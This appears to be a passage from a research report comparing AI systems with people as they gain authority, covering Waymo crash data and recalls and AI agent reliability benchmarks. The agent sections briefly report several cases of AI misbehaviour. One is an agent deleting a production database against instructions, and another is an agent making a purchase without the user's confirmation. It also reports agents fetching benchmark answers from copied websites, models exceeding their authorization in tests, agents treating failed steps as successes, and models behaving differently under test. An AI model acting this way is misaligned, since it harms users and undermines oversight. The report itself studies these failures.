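Clear outcomes seem to matter most. Every question in the forecasting contests had an answer that both sides could check, and doctors can confirm a suspected breast cancer with a biopsy. The bail records lack the outcome for many defendants, and the Utah results contain only doctors' opinions. Developers therefore have less to learn from in the last two cases, and anyone comparing their systems with people has less evidence.

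AI systems may depend less on quick feedback than people do. A missed breast cancer can take two years to appear, and the radiologist who cleared the scan may never hear about it. Developers can avoid the wait by training software on old scans with recorded outcomes. The delay becomes a problem again if scanners or patients change, because the old records may then be a poor guide.

It is less clear how much machines benefit when cases change little over time. One year's mammograms look much like the next year's, which should favour a machine. But the forecasting questions were new every week, and the bots still matched the professionals. An old-fashioned formula could not have done this, because someone would have had to choose its variables before knowing the questions. The Wisconsin risk scores used the same few facts for every defendant, yet they did worse than the judge.

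Access to information may explain some of this. The bots could read the same news as the professionals, and much more of it. The risk scores were based on a few lines of a defendant's history, while the judge had the whole hearing. Extra information doesn't always help, since experts had it in most of the older studies and still failed to beat the formula. But a system that decides alone needs some way to learn the facts that a person in the room would notice.

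Four jobs are too few to separate these explanations, and the studies tested different kinds of AI with different amounts of authority. But they do suggest that mistakes about AI's accuracy are more likely when outcomes are missing. For example, no one can observe whether a defendant held in jail would have returned to court, so an institution could give a system more authority for years without finding out that people were better at the job. When outcomes are clear, developers can see that a system did worse than people, as the bots did in 2025, and can improve it.

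## Driverless cars: what happened to crash rates as their permitted territory grew

Waymo's robotaxis are the best-measured example of a machine gaining authority, because crashes are easier to count than wrong bail decisions and Waymo has published its crash rate throughout a long expansion. Its American rivals are harder to judge because, as IIHS notes, companies must report crashes to the federal regulator but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage.

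### From Phoenix to the freeways

Waymo started in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, and for years an employee sat at the wheel, ready to take over. In 2020 the company opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix. It expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024, and began serving some airports. Its driverless rides used only ordinary streets until November 2025, when Waymo added freeways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. By November 2026 it operated in 15 metropolitan areas, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

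Removing the employee let the cars decide alone. The later steps only expanded the kinds of places where they do so.

### Crash rates from 7 million to 271 million miles

The table compares Waymo's injury crashes per million miles with its human baseline at five dates. Each row covers all driverless miles up to that date unless noted otherwise.

| Data up to | Driverless miles | Waymo | Human baseline | Waymo's rate compared with baseline |
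|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 7.1 million | about 0.6 | 2.80 | 80% lower |
| December 2024 | 44 million (Phoenix and San Francisco only) | – | – | 81% lower |
| September 2025 | 127 million | 0.74 | 3.97 | 81% lower |
| December 2025 | 171 million | 0.71 | 3.90 | 82% lower |
| June 2026 | 271 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

The 80% figure is from a paper by Kusano and colleagues, which Jang (2026) summarizes in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* ("ADS" stands for automated driving system). Boing Boing (2025) reported the figure for December 2024. The last three rows come from successive versions of Waymo's safety data page.

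Waymo's advantage over human drivers has barely changed. The 2023 estimate is the least certain because it is based on only about four injury crashes. Waymo has since started comparing its cars with people driving in the same parts of each city, which raised the human baseline by 29%. The same change would have made the 2023 advantage about 84%.

Because these are running totals, they respond slowly to recent changes. Subtracting the totals Waymo published for December 2025 from the June 2026 ones gives a better idea of recent driving. In the four cities both versions cover, the cars drove about 92 million miles in the first half of 2026 and had about 54 injury crashes, or 0.59 per million miles. At their earlier rate they would have had about 66, but the drop is small enough to be luck.

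Some of the improvement may also come from driving on easier streets. The human baseline fell by about 5% between September 2025 and June 2026, apparently because Waymo did more of its driving in places where people crash less. In San Francisco, the baseline fell from 7.91 to 6.71. Waymo's own crash rate fell by about 9% over the same period, so the change in where it drove could account for roughly half of that decline.

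The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that the newspaper's analysis of federal data also found a falling crash rate per mile. Accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles still tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road. In June 2025, however, the federal regulator stopped requiring reports of many crashes with less than $1,000 of damage, so a rate based on every reported crash would have dropped then even if the cars drove exactly as before. The rates in the table don't have this problem because companies must still report all injury crashes.

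Crash counts without mileage are even less informative. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars were in 536 of the 572 crashes involving autonomous vehicles in California in 2026, as of November 19. That share is high mostly because so many of the state's driverless cars belong to Waymo.

### Serious crashes and other people's mistakes

The gap has widened for crashes that seriously injure or kill someone. Waymo had 90% fewer of these than its human baseline by September 2025, 94% fewer by March 2026 (Quartz, 2026), and 95% fewer by June. These percentages are based on very few Waymo crashes. The company's published rates imply three by September 2025 and no more by June 2026, after another 144 million miles. At the human rate, there would have been about 28 more over that distance. Some recent cases may be missing, because Waymo uses police reports to decide whether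 an injury was serious, and classes a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time.

Other drivers may explain why the gap in overall injury crashes has stopped growing. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had been in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the human rate. But they had been in 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected, and these now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

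In most of these rear-end crashes, the Waymo was probably the car in front. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found in *Rise of the machines* that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Jang looked at more serious rear-end crashes across all the driverless companies and found that another vehicle hit the driverless car about eight times as often as the driverless car hit another vehicle.

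Robotaxis might cause some of these crashes by braking abruptly. But other drivers still hit them from behind less often than they hit human-driven cars, so the effect is unlikely to be large. As robotaxis make fewer mistakes, other people cause a larger share of the remaining crashes, and better software can prevent only some of those crashes.

Other drivers' mistakes are a more likely explanation for the steady gap of about 82% than the tolerance model, in which institutions use each improvement to take on harder cases. The steady gap fits that model, but the human baseline suggests that Waymo's streets have become slightly easier.

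### How Waymo builds the human baseline

Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where its cars operate. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It then makes two adjustments that both raise this rate.

Waymo divides the recorded human crash rate by 0.68 because drivers don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. It also weights the human baseline by how much its own cars drive in each cell of about half a square mile, because people mostly hail rides in busy districts, where crashes are more common. According to Waymo's (2025) notes on changes to its data page, introducing the weighting in October 2024 raised the baseline from 2.97 to 3.84.

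Both adjustments are reasonable, but they increase Waymo's estimated advantage. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the June 2026 baseline would be about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower instead of 82%. Without either adjustment, the baseline would be about 2.0 and Waymo's rate would still be 66% lower, assuming the location adjustment is as large as it was in 2024.

Robotaxis also often drive with nobody inside, which makes a crash less likely to injure someone even if the car drives no better. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the more serious crashes, someone was hurt in 14% of those with an empty driverless car, 44% of those with a passenger in the driverless car, and 66% of those with human drivers. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference in how often someone was hurt in driverless and human crashes.

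If Waymo's cars had always carried passengers, and injury crashes had increased in line with Jang's figures, the injury crash rate would be about 1.04 per million miles, or 72% below the human baseline. Waymo responds that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and its rate of airbag crashes is also 82% lower. This is good evidence that most of its advantage comes from avoiding crashes.

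The cars are also newer than most vehicles on the road. Waymo cites a study in which its researchers and the insurer Swiss Re examined insurance claims over 25 million miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers in general and 90% lower than for people driving recent models, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference.

Waymo hasn't been able to adjust for the time of day. Crashes are more common late at night, but the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages.

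### The insurance institute's estimate

IIHS, which insurers fund, made a separate estimate using crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes on public roads and judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22% of them to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles of driving with no one at the wheel. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot.

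The institute found 68% fewer crashes overall, but the results varied widely by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin.

The Austin figure is weak evidence because Waymo began operating there only in the last year of the study. Waymo's own data now cover 21 million miles in Austin and show 84% fewer injury crashes than the human baseline.

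The San Francisco result is harder to explain, since Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. IIHS also counted crashes that caused only damage, and Waymo says Californian police records miss many of these, which would make human drivers look safer than they are. But the same records cover Los Angeles, where IIHS found a much larger gap. Location may explain part of the difference, because IIHS used regional mileage figures, so its human baseline for San Francisco may include many streets that are quieter than those where Waymo's passengers usually travel.

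Teoh and colleagues think that reading every description by hand will become unworkable as the number of driverless cars grows. IIHS's president, David Harkey, says federal data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. The best outside check on Waymo's figures therefore stops at the end of 2024, before the cars carried passengers on freeways.

### On and off the freeways

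Freeways have no pedestrians or traffic lights, but mistakes there happen at much higher speeds. In April and May 2026, some of Waymo's cars in Arizona and California failed to recognize closed ramps and construction zones. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, passenger Elliot Slade said that his car sped up as it drove through a construction zone and that police chased it.

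Waymo stopped freeway rides in May. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars. Potter says the recall filing described more than a dozen times when cars drove into closed freeway work zones. Waymo resumed freeway rides over the summer and added Austin's freeways in September.

But the problem came back. The Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports, from Waymo's later recall filing, that eight cars entered freeway lanes closed off with cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles between October 1 and November 6. Three of them apparently drove into a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on November 5. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

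Waymo restricted where its cars could drive on November 6, but three more entered a construction area on November 9. Two days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in other states too.

None of the 11 drives into closed lanes caused a collision or an injury, so they would not have changed Waymo's crash rate. Waymo's published comparison would have excluded them anyway, because it covers only surface streets. Waymo had a very good safety record when it opened freeways to passengers in November 2025, but that record was for driving on surface streets.

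It is hard to tell how bad the 11 incidents are compared with human driving, because people also drive into closed lanes and these reports don't include how often. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, so there were about four incidents per million rides in those six weeks. The rate on freeways was higher, because many of those rides never used one. The DMV was mainly worried that the incidents kept happening in places where people work on foot near traffic, even after Waymo had tried to fix the cause.

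Waymo filed a recall for the closed-lane problem on November 19. The recall covers all 4,488 of the company's driverless cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The cars had temporary restrictions by November 11, but the permanent fix was not ready when Waymo announced the recall. California's ban will last until the company shows that its cars can recognize and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

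### Broken rules that crash rates miss

The closed-lane recall is one of several in which Waymo's cars broke a traffic rule or drove somewhere they should not have.

| What the cars did | When Waymo recalled them | Cars recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Passed school buses that had red lights flashing and a stop arm out | December 2025 | about 3,000 |
| Drove into standing water | 2026 | more than 3,000 |
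| Drove into freeway construction zones | June 2026 | nearly 3,900 |
| Drove into closed freeway lanes | November 2026 | 4,488 |
| Moved off against a police officer's hand signal | November 2026 | 4,488 |

Mistakes like these rarely cause a crash, so they barely affect the crash rate. If a fleet illegally passed 1,000 school buses, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting a child each time, the expected number of injured children would be 0.1. Nobody would notice that among the roughly 180 injury crashes Waymo's cars have had, but most people would consider the behaviour unacceptable. Regulators can act on such errors before anyone is hurt, as California did on the freeways.

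The hand-signal recall did follow a collision. In May, a Waymo correctly stopped when an officer directing traffic signaled it to. Passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer. Once the junction ahead looked clear, the car moved off without permission and hit another vehicle. The software had recognized the signal but did not keep following it when the officer was out of sight. Waymo finished updating the cars on November 6.

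The school bus problem has lasted longer. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the federal regulator opened a new inquiry in November 2026 because cars were still passing stopped buses. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix. This weakens the argument that one update can correct a mistake in every copy.

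Waymo suspended its service in Georgia and Texas in May 2026 because of flooded roads. A street where a company has tested its cars can flood within hours, and the car has to recognize by itself that the street is no longer inside its operating domain.

The evidence on crashes is strong and favours Waymo. Its record on rule-breaking is harder to judge because there is no comparable human baseline. Human drivers also illegally pass school buses and drive into floods, but nobody records every trip they make, so the recalls don't show that Waymo's cars break more rules than people do. The main warning sign is that some violations continued after the company thought it had fixed them.

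### How far one city's record predicts another

An insurer has to price a robotaxi company's liability in a new city before the company has driven there. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) studies this problem using 648 Waymo crashes from June 2025 to April 2026. The data include every crash that Waymo had to report in four cities, however minor, so the rates are much higher than injury-crash rates.

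A standard insurance formula combines a city's own record with the average for all the cities:

estimated rate = Z × city's own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate

Z = miles driven in the city ÷ (miles driven in the city + K)

Z is the weight given to the city's own record. K is larger when a city's crash rate varies a lot from one period to the next, and smaller when there are large, lasting differences between cities. Jang's figures imply a K of about 56 million miles, so a city's own record gets as much weight as the average only after about that much driving.

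| City | Miles (millions) | Own crash rate | Z | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

The average rate is 5.59 crashes per million miles. Austin's rate is the highest, but it affects the estimate only slightly because the cars had driven so little there.

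Austin's crash rate is probably overstated. Jang had no mileage by city for these months, so he split the total according to each city's share of Waymo's cumulative miles through the end of 2025. Austin was growing faster than the other cities, so this method probably undercounted its miles. Judging by Waymo's own totals, its cars drove at least 10 million miles there in that time, which would lower the rate to about 7 or less.

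Differences between cities still matter. Jang left out each city in turn and predicted its crashes from the other three. A model with a single crash rate for all cities predicted far less accurately than models that allowed cities to differ.

The model's forecasts are very uncertain for cities with no driverless record. Its 95% range is 0.2 to 3.9 crashes per million miles for Denver and 0.05 to 11.3 for Miami. These ranges are more useful than the middle estimates, 0.98 and 0.68, which look too low because none of the four cities had a rate below 2.9. The forecasts for new cities seem to leave out the effect of the software version most of the cars use, which, in the model, accounts for much of the current crash rate.

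Waymo's injury data are more encouraging. Its injury crash rates range from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, and vary much less between cities than the human baselines do. In Atlanta, the newest city in the data, Waymo has driven 8.6 million miles with 87% fewer injury crashes than the human baseline. So far, Waymo has maintained its good record on surface streets as it has expanded to new cities.

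But the places where people crash most are not always the hardest for the software. Waymo's injury crash rate is highest in Los Angeles, where the human baseline is less than half of San Francisco's. This makes it difficult to predict which new places will be hard for it.

Jang tried to improve the predictions by measuring how similar cities are in street layout, population and records of human crashes. By this measure, Austin is much like Phoenix, and Boston is much like San Francisco. With only four cities, the method did no better than treating them all as different members of one group. His simulations suggest that a reliable test of the method would need about twelve cities. Waymo already operates in more than that, so such a test may soon be possible.

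Such a test would still be about moving from one city's streets to another's. Jang warns that measures based on maps and human crashes could miss problems specific to driverless cars, such as those in construction zones. Waymo's cars had trouble with freeway construction zones in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the Bay Area, so the kind of road mattered more than the city.

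## Whether AI agents become reliable as fast as they become capable

A robotaxi does one job repeatedly, so its engineers can measure how often it goes wrong. Agents, by contrast, do many kinds of work, and a single task may take hundreds of steps, such as opening files, searching records and writing code. An agent can therefore get nearly every step right and still fail most of its tasks.

### How small errors compound

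Suppose an agent has the same chance of success at every step, and a single mistake ruins the task. Then:

chance of finishing = (chance of success per step)^(number of steps)

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If tasks become ten times longer, the agent has to make mistakes a tenth as often to keep the same chance of finishing. An organisation that keeps giving its agents longer tasks could therefore see more failures even while the agents improve.

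The formula overstates failure when agents can notice and fix their mistakes. An agent that goes wrong at 1% of steps but fixes nine out of ten mistakes in time will finish about 90% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) attributes AI's growing ability to complete longer tasks mainly to greater reliability and skill at adapting to mistakes.

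The formula also assumes that mistakes are spread randomly. Across 100 tasks of 100 steps each, an error rate of 1% per step produces about 100 mistakes. Those mistakes would cause about 63 tasks to fail if they were scattered at random, but no more than ten if they all fell in the ten hardest tasks.

Tests of agents on office work suggest that a task's difficulty can affect their success more than its length. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested 14 models on 507 tasks, such as processing refunds and updating insurance claims, and checked whether the models changed the right records and nothing else. The models succeeded on 40% of travel bookings, which needed 8.8 actions on average, but on only 33% of car insurance tasks, which needed 4.7.

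Agents still had trouble recovering from a tool error, a failed check or an unsuccessful search. This was the main problem in about 80% of failures. Sometimes the agent carried on as if the step had worked.

Some mistakes are also hard to undo. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database, the live data a running service depends on, despite being told not to. The paper also mentions Operator, an OpenAI agent that bought something without the user's confirmation. A shop may refund an unwanted purchase, but a deleted database can be restored only if a copy survives. These two cases don't show how often agents do such things.

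### Running the same task five times

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton studied whether agents had become more reliable as they became more accurate. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over the 24 months to mid-2026, on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 tasks that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In the second, τ-bench, the agent works in customer service for an airline and can issue refunds or change bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used only the other 26.

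Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was. A language model then looked for broken rules. From all this they calculated twelve metrics:

- Four measure consistency: whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same.
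- Three measure robustness, which is how well accuracy holds up when tools fail, formats change or someone rewords the request.
- Three measure predictability: calibration, the ability to tell successes from failures, and a score that combines the two.
- Two measure safety: how often the agent breaks a rule and how harmful the violations are.

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because an agent could behave well 99% of the time and do catastrophic harm in the other 1%, and an average would hide that.

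The formula for outcome consistency is:

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of runs in which the agent completes a given task, and the researchers average the result over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. With p = 0.9 the score is 0.8², or 0.64, and the agent's chance of completing the task five times in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

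An early version of the paper used a faulty formula that scored any task zero unless all five runs agreed. The corrected formula gives 0.36 for four successes out of five. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the updated results, credits four readers with spotting the mistake. The corrected score is still slightly too high on average with only five runs. An agent with a true success rate of 90% would average about 0.71, because five runs often miss its occasional failures.

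### What improved

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and tiny on GAIA, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Comparing the least and most accurate agents on the tracker shows which parts of reliability differ most. All scores except accuracy run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

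| | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Telling successes from failures | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Coping with reworded requests | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Following rules | 0.67 | 0.99 |

Calibration and rule-following improved most. The newest models broke far fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. The most common remaining violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. OpenAI reports similar progress in its test of whether a model exceeds its authorization when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorization 48% of the time and the later GPT-6 Astra never did, although models may behave differently when they recognize a test.

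Consistency improved less. The weakest agent's score of 0.80 is high mainly because it consistently fails. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Agents also tended to take the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit.

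The tracker's figures are somewhat more encouraging than the paper's summary. The four most accurate agents, which complete 75% to 80% of tasks, also have the highest outcome consistency, at 0.81 to 0.87. The other eleven score between 0.55 and 0.80. But even a score of 0.85 means 16% to 23% of tasks succeeded on some runs and failed on others. A company that tested such an agent once on each task would not know which tasks those were.

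### Knowing when they are wrong

An agent can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't show which of its answers are wrong. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish its successes from its failures. The Princeton team therefore also measured how often an agent was more confident about a success than about a failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The most accurate agent scored 0.54, and the best of the 15 scored 0.75. On GAIA, scores had not noticeably improved, and some of the newest models scored lower than earlier ones.

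This weakness makes it harder to give agents authority safely. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 tasks and fails on 200, and its employer has time to check only 200 of the results. Checking the 200 least confident answers would catch every failure if the agent were always less confident in its failures than in its successes, but only about 40 if its confidence were unrelated to whether it succeeded.

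A related weakness is that models guess when they don't know a fact. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with a test called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model fails to answer correctly, including those it declines to answer. The firm reported the first figure below in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and the others in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

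| Model | Developer | How often it guessed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

These are all leading models from the autumn of 2026, so large gaps in age don't explain the differences. Developers seem to have a good deal of control over how readily a model guesses. The comparison is inexact because the firm ran the OpenAI and Anthropic models at maximum effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort.

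A high rate of wrong guesses on questions a model can't answer does not always mean more wrong answers overall, because the total also depends on how much the model knows. A model that knows 80% of the answers and guesses wrongly on half of the rest is wrong 10% of the time. One that knows only 50% and guesses wrongly on 11% of the rest is wrong 5.5% of the time, but it leaves nearly half the questions unanswered. The second model may suit a hospital that can refer those questions to a doctor, but it would be less useful in a job with nobody to refer them to.

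### How far the Princeton result holds

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their study. The two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. They tested only one scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps) on each benchmark, and a different one might have produced different results. The language model they used to look for broken rules can make mistakes. Where possible, they turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than these scores suggest.

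In earlier tests, agents could find GAIA's answers in a file on the test computer or on websites that copied the benchmark, and some went straight to those websites. The researchers also removed the answers from the file and blocked common sites that hosted copies before producing the final results.

Two equally accurate agents can differ in whether they fail on the same tasks each time, which determines whether an employer can safely hand over any of those tasks. One objection to measuring reliability separately is that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway, since an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent. The researchers accept this but point out that no current agent is close to perfect on realistic tasks, and that people keep designing harder ones.

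Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. Someone looking for new ideas wants different answers each time. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and suggest that users omit any metric that doesn't fit their purpose, or give it less weight. That is reasonable for brainstorming, but a customer asking for a refund should get the same decision whenever the facts are the same.

Li and colleagues provide the best evidence on newer models. They ran every model 20 times on each of their 507 office tasks. The table compares the average success rate with the share of tasks on which all 20 attempts succeeded.

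| Model | Average success | All 20 attempts succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 11.8% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, have almost the same average success, but Astra is dependable on more than two and a half times as many tasks. Astra's average is about a quarter higher than that of GPT-5.2, one of the 15 models in the Princeton study, while the share of tasks it completes every time is four times as high. Among OpenAI's models, at least, consistency has recently improved faster than average success on this benchmark. This is an exception to the Princeton finding, though it comes from one set of simulated office tasks.

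Even 20 successes in a row don't prove that an agent is safe to run unsupervised. An agent with a 5% chance of failing each task would still succeed at all 20 about 36% of the time.

Other recent tests found larger drops when agents had to succeed every time. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent running Anthropic's Sonnet completed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 12 on all five. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), coding agents completed two to three times as many tasks at least once in three attempts as they did on all three. A single success is therefore poor evidence that an agent can do a job repeatedly.

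### Longer tasks at 50% and 80% success

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do comes from METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models. It gives skilled people and AI agents the same tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how an agent's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the agent is expected to complete half the time. The time horizon is not how long the agent can work by itself. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

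*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the 50% horizon, the length of task that AI agents complete half the time, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recently it has doubled about every four months. This would be very fast progress if succeeding half the time were good enough.

The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. In February 2026, the estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours at 50% and just over one hour at 80%. METR corrected a statistical mistake the following month, so these figures are approximate. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives an 80% estimate of about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May. When METR added that model, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

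The compounding of errors across steps explains only part of the gap between an agent's 50% and 80% horizons. An agent with 99% success per step has an 80% chance of finishing a 22-step task and a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step task, so its 50% horizon would be about three times its 80% horizon. For Opus 4.6 the ratio was about 14. It was larger because agents find some short tasks hard and some long ones easy.

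METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take people about two hours and 17 minutes, a length known as its 50% horizon. But its success rate varied among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR says that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. What this means for errors depends on whether organisations also lengthen the tasks they hand over. METR's curve has this form:

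odds of success = (50% horizon ÷ task length)^b

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 80% success means odds of 4. The exponent b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and the two horizons for Opus 4.6 imply a value of about 0.53. If the model's 50% horizon doubled and b stayed the same, its failure rate on one-hour tasks would fall from about 20% to 15%. But if users also doubled the length of their tasks to two hours, the failure rate would stay at about 20%.

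This is another way error rates could stay flat while AI improves quickly. It also shows why growth in the horizon can sound more impressive than the fall in errors. On this curve, cutting failures on one-hour tasks from 20% to 1% would take about nine doublings of the horizon, or roughly three years if it doubles every four months.

That calculation is speculative. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few badly designed tasks could distort the result. It expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Fithian re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Increasing a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes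 to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied the assumptions about how long people take to complete the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. If the human times were all too high or all too low by as much as people usually differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Estimates are least certain for the longest tasks, because METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks.

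METR's newest assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers longer and more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

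One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding correct results, which is easiest when a computer can check the answer. Computers can run code to see whether it works, but nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice.

### Success rates inside AI companies

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, which real work often lacks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete the company's real research tasks without help.

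| Human working time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, but they still failed on more than half of the shorter tasks. They succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but 35% when launching them and 25% when writing code for the systems that run OpenAI's models.

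Naam argues that such records make the benchmark horizons look badly misleading. He estimates that the 80% horizon for real work is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to account for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. He says OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would predict.

Part of the discrepancy comes from how the two sides measure time. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, while someone who already knows the code may finish the same task up to ten times faster. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes might therefore take METR's testers more than two hours. Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. But an employer's staff already know its systems, so the company records are probably the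 better guide for deciding what to automate.

### Random errors and repeated ones

In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues examine whether AI failures become more random as tasks get longer. They divide a model's errors into bias and variance, much as Kahneman and colleagues separated bias from noise in human judgement. They call the share of error from variance "incoherence" and measure it by giving models the same tasks repeatedly and comparing the results.

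In all the researchers' tests, failures became more incoherent the longer models spent reasoning or taking actions. Larger models' failures were more incoherent than smaller ones' in several settings, but the effect of size varied between experiments. The researchers therefore doubt that making models bigger will alone remove random errors. They expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

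A model's total error can fall even as the random share of it grows. Suppose a model's squared bias is 4 and its variance is 1, so 20% of its error is random. If developers reduce the squared bias to 1 and leave the variance alone, total error falls from 5 to 2, and the random share rises to 50%. The finding is about the kind of mistake to expect on long tasks, and it fits the mixed results Rabanser and colleagues found when they repeated the same task.

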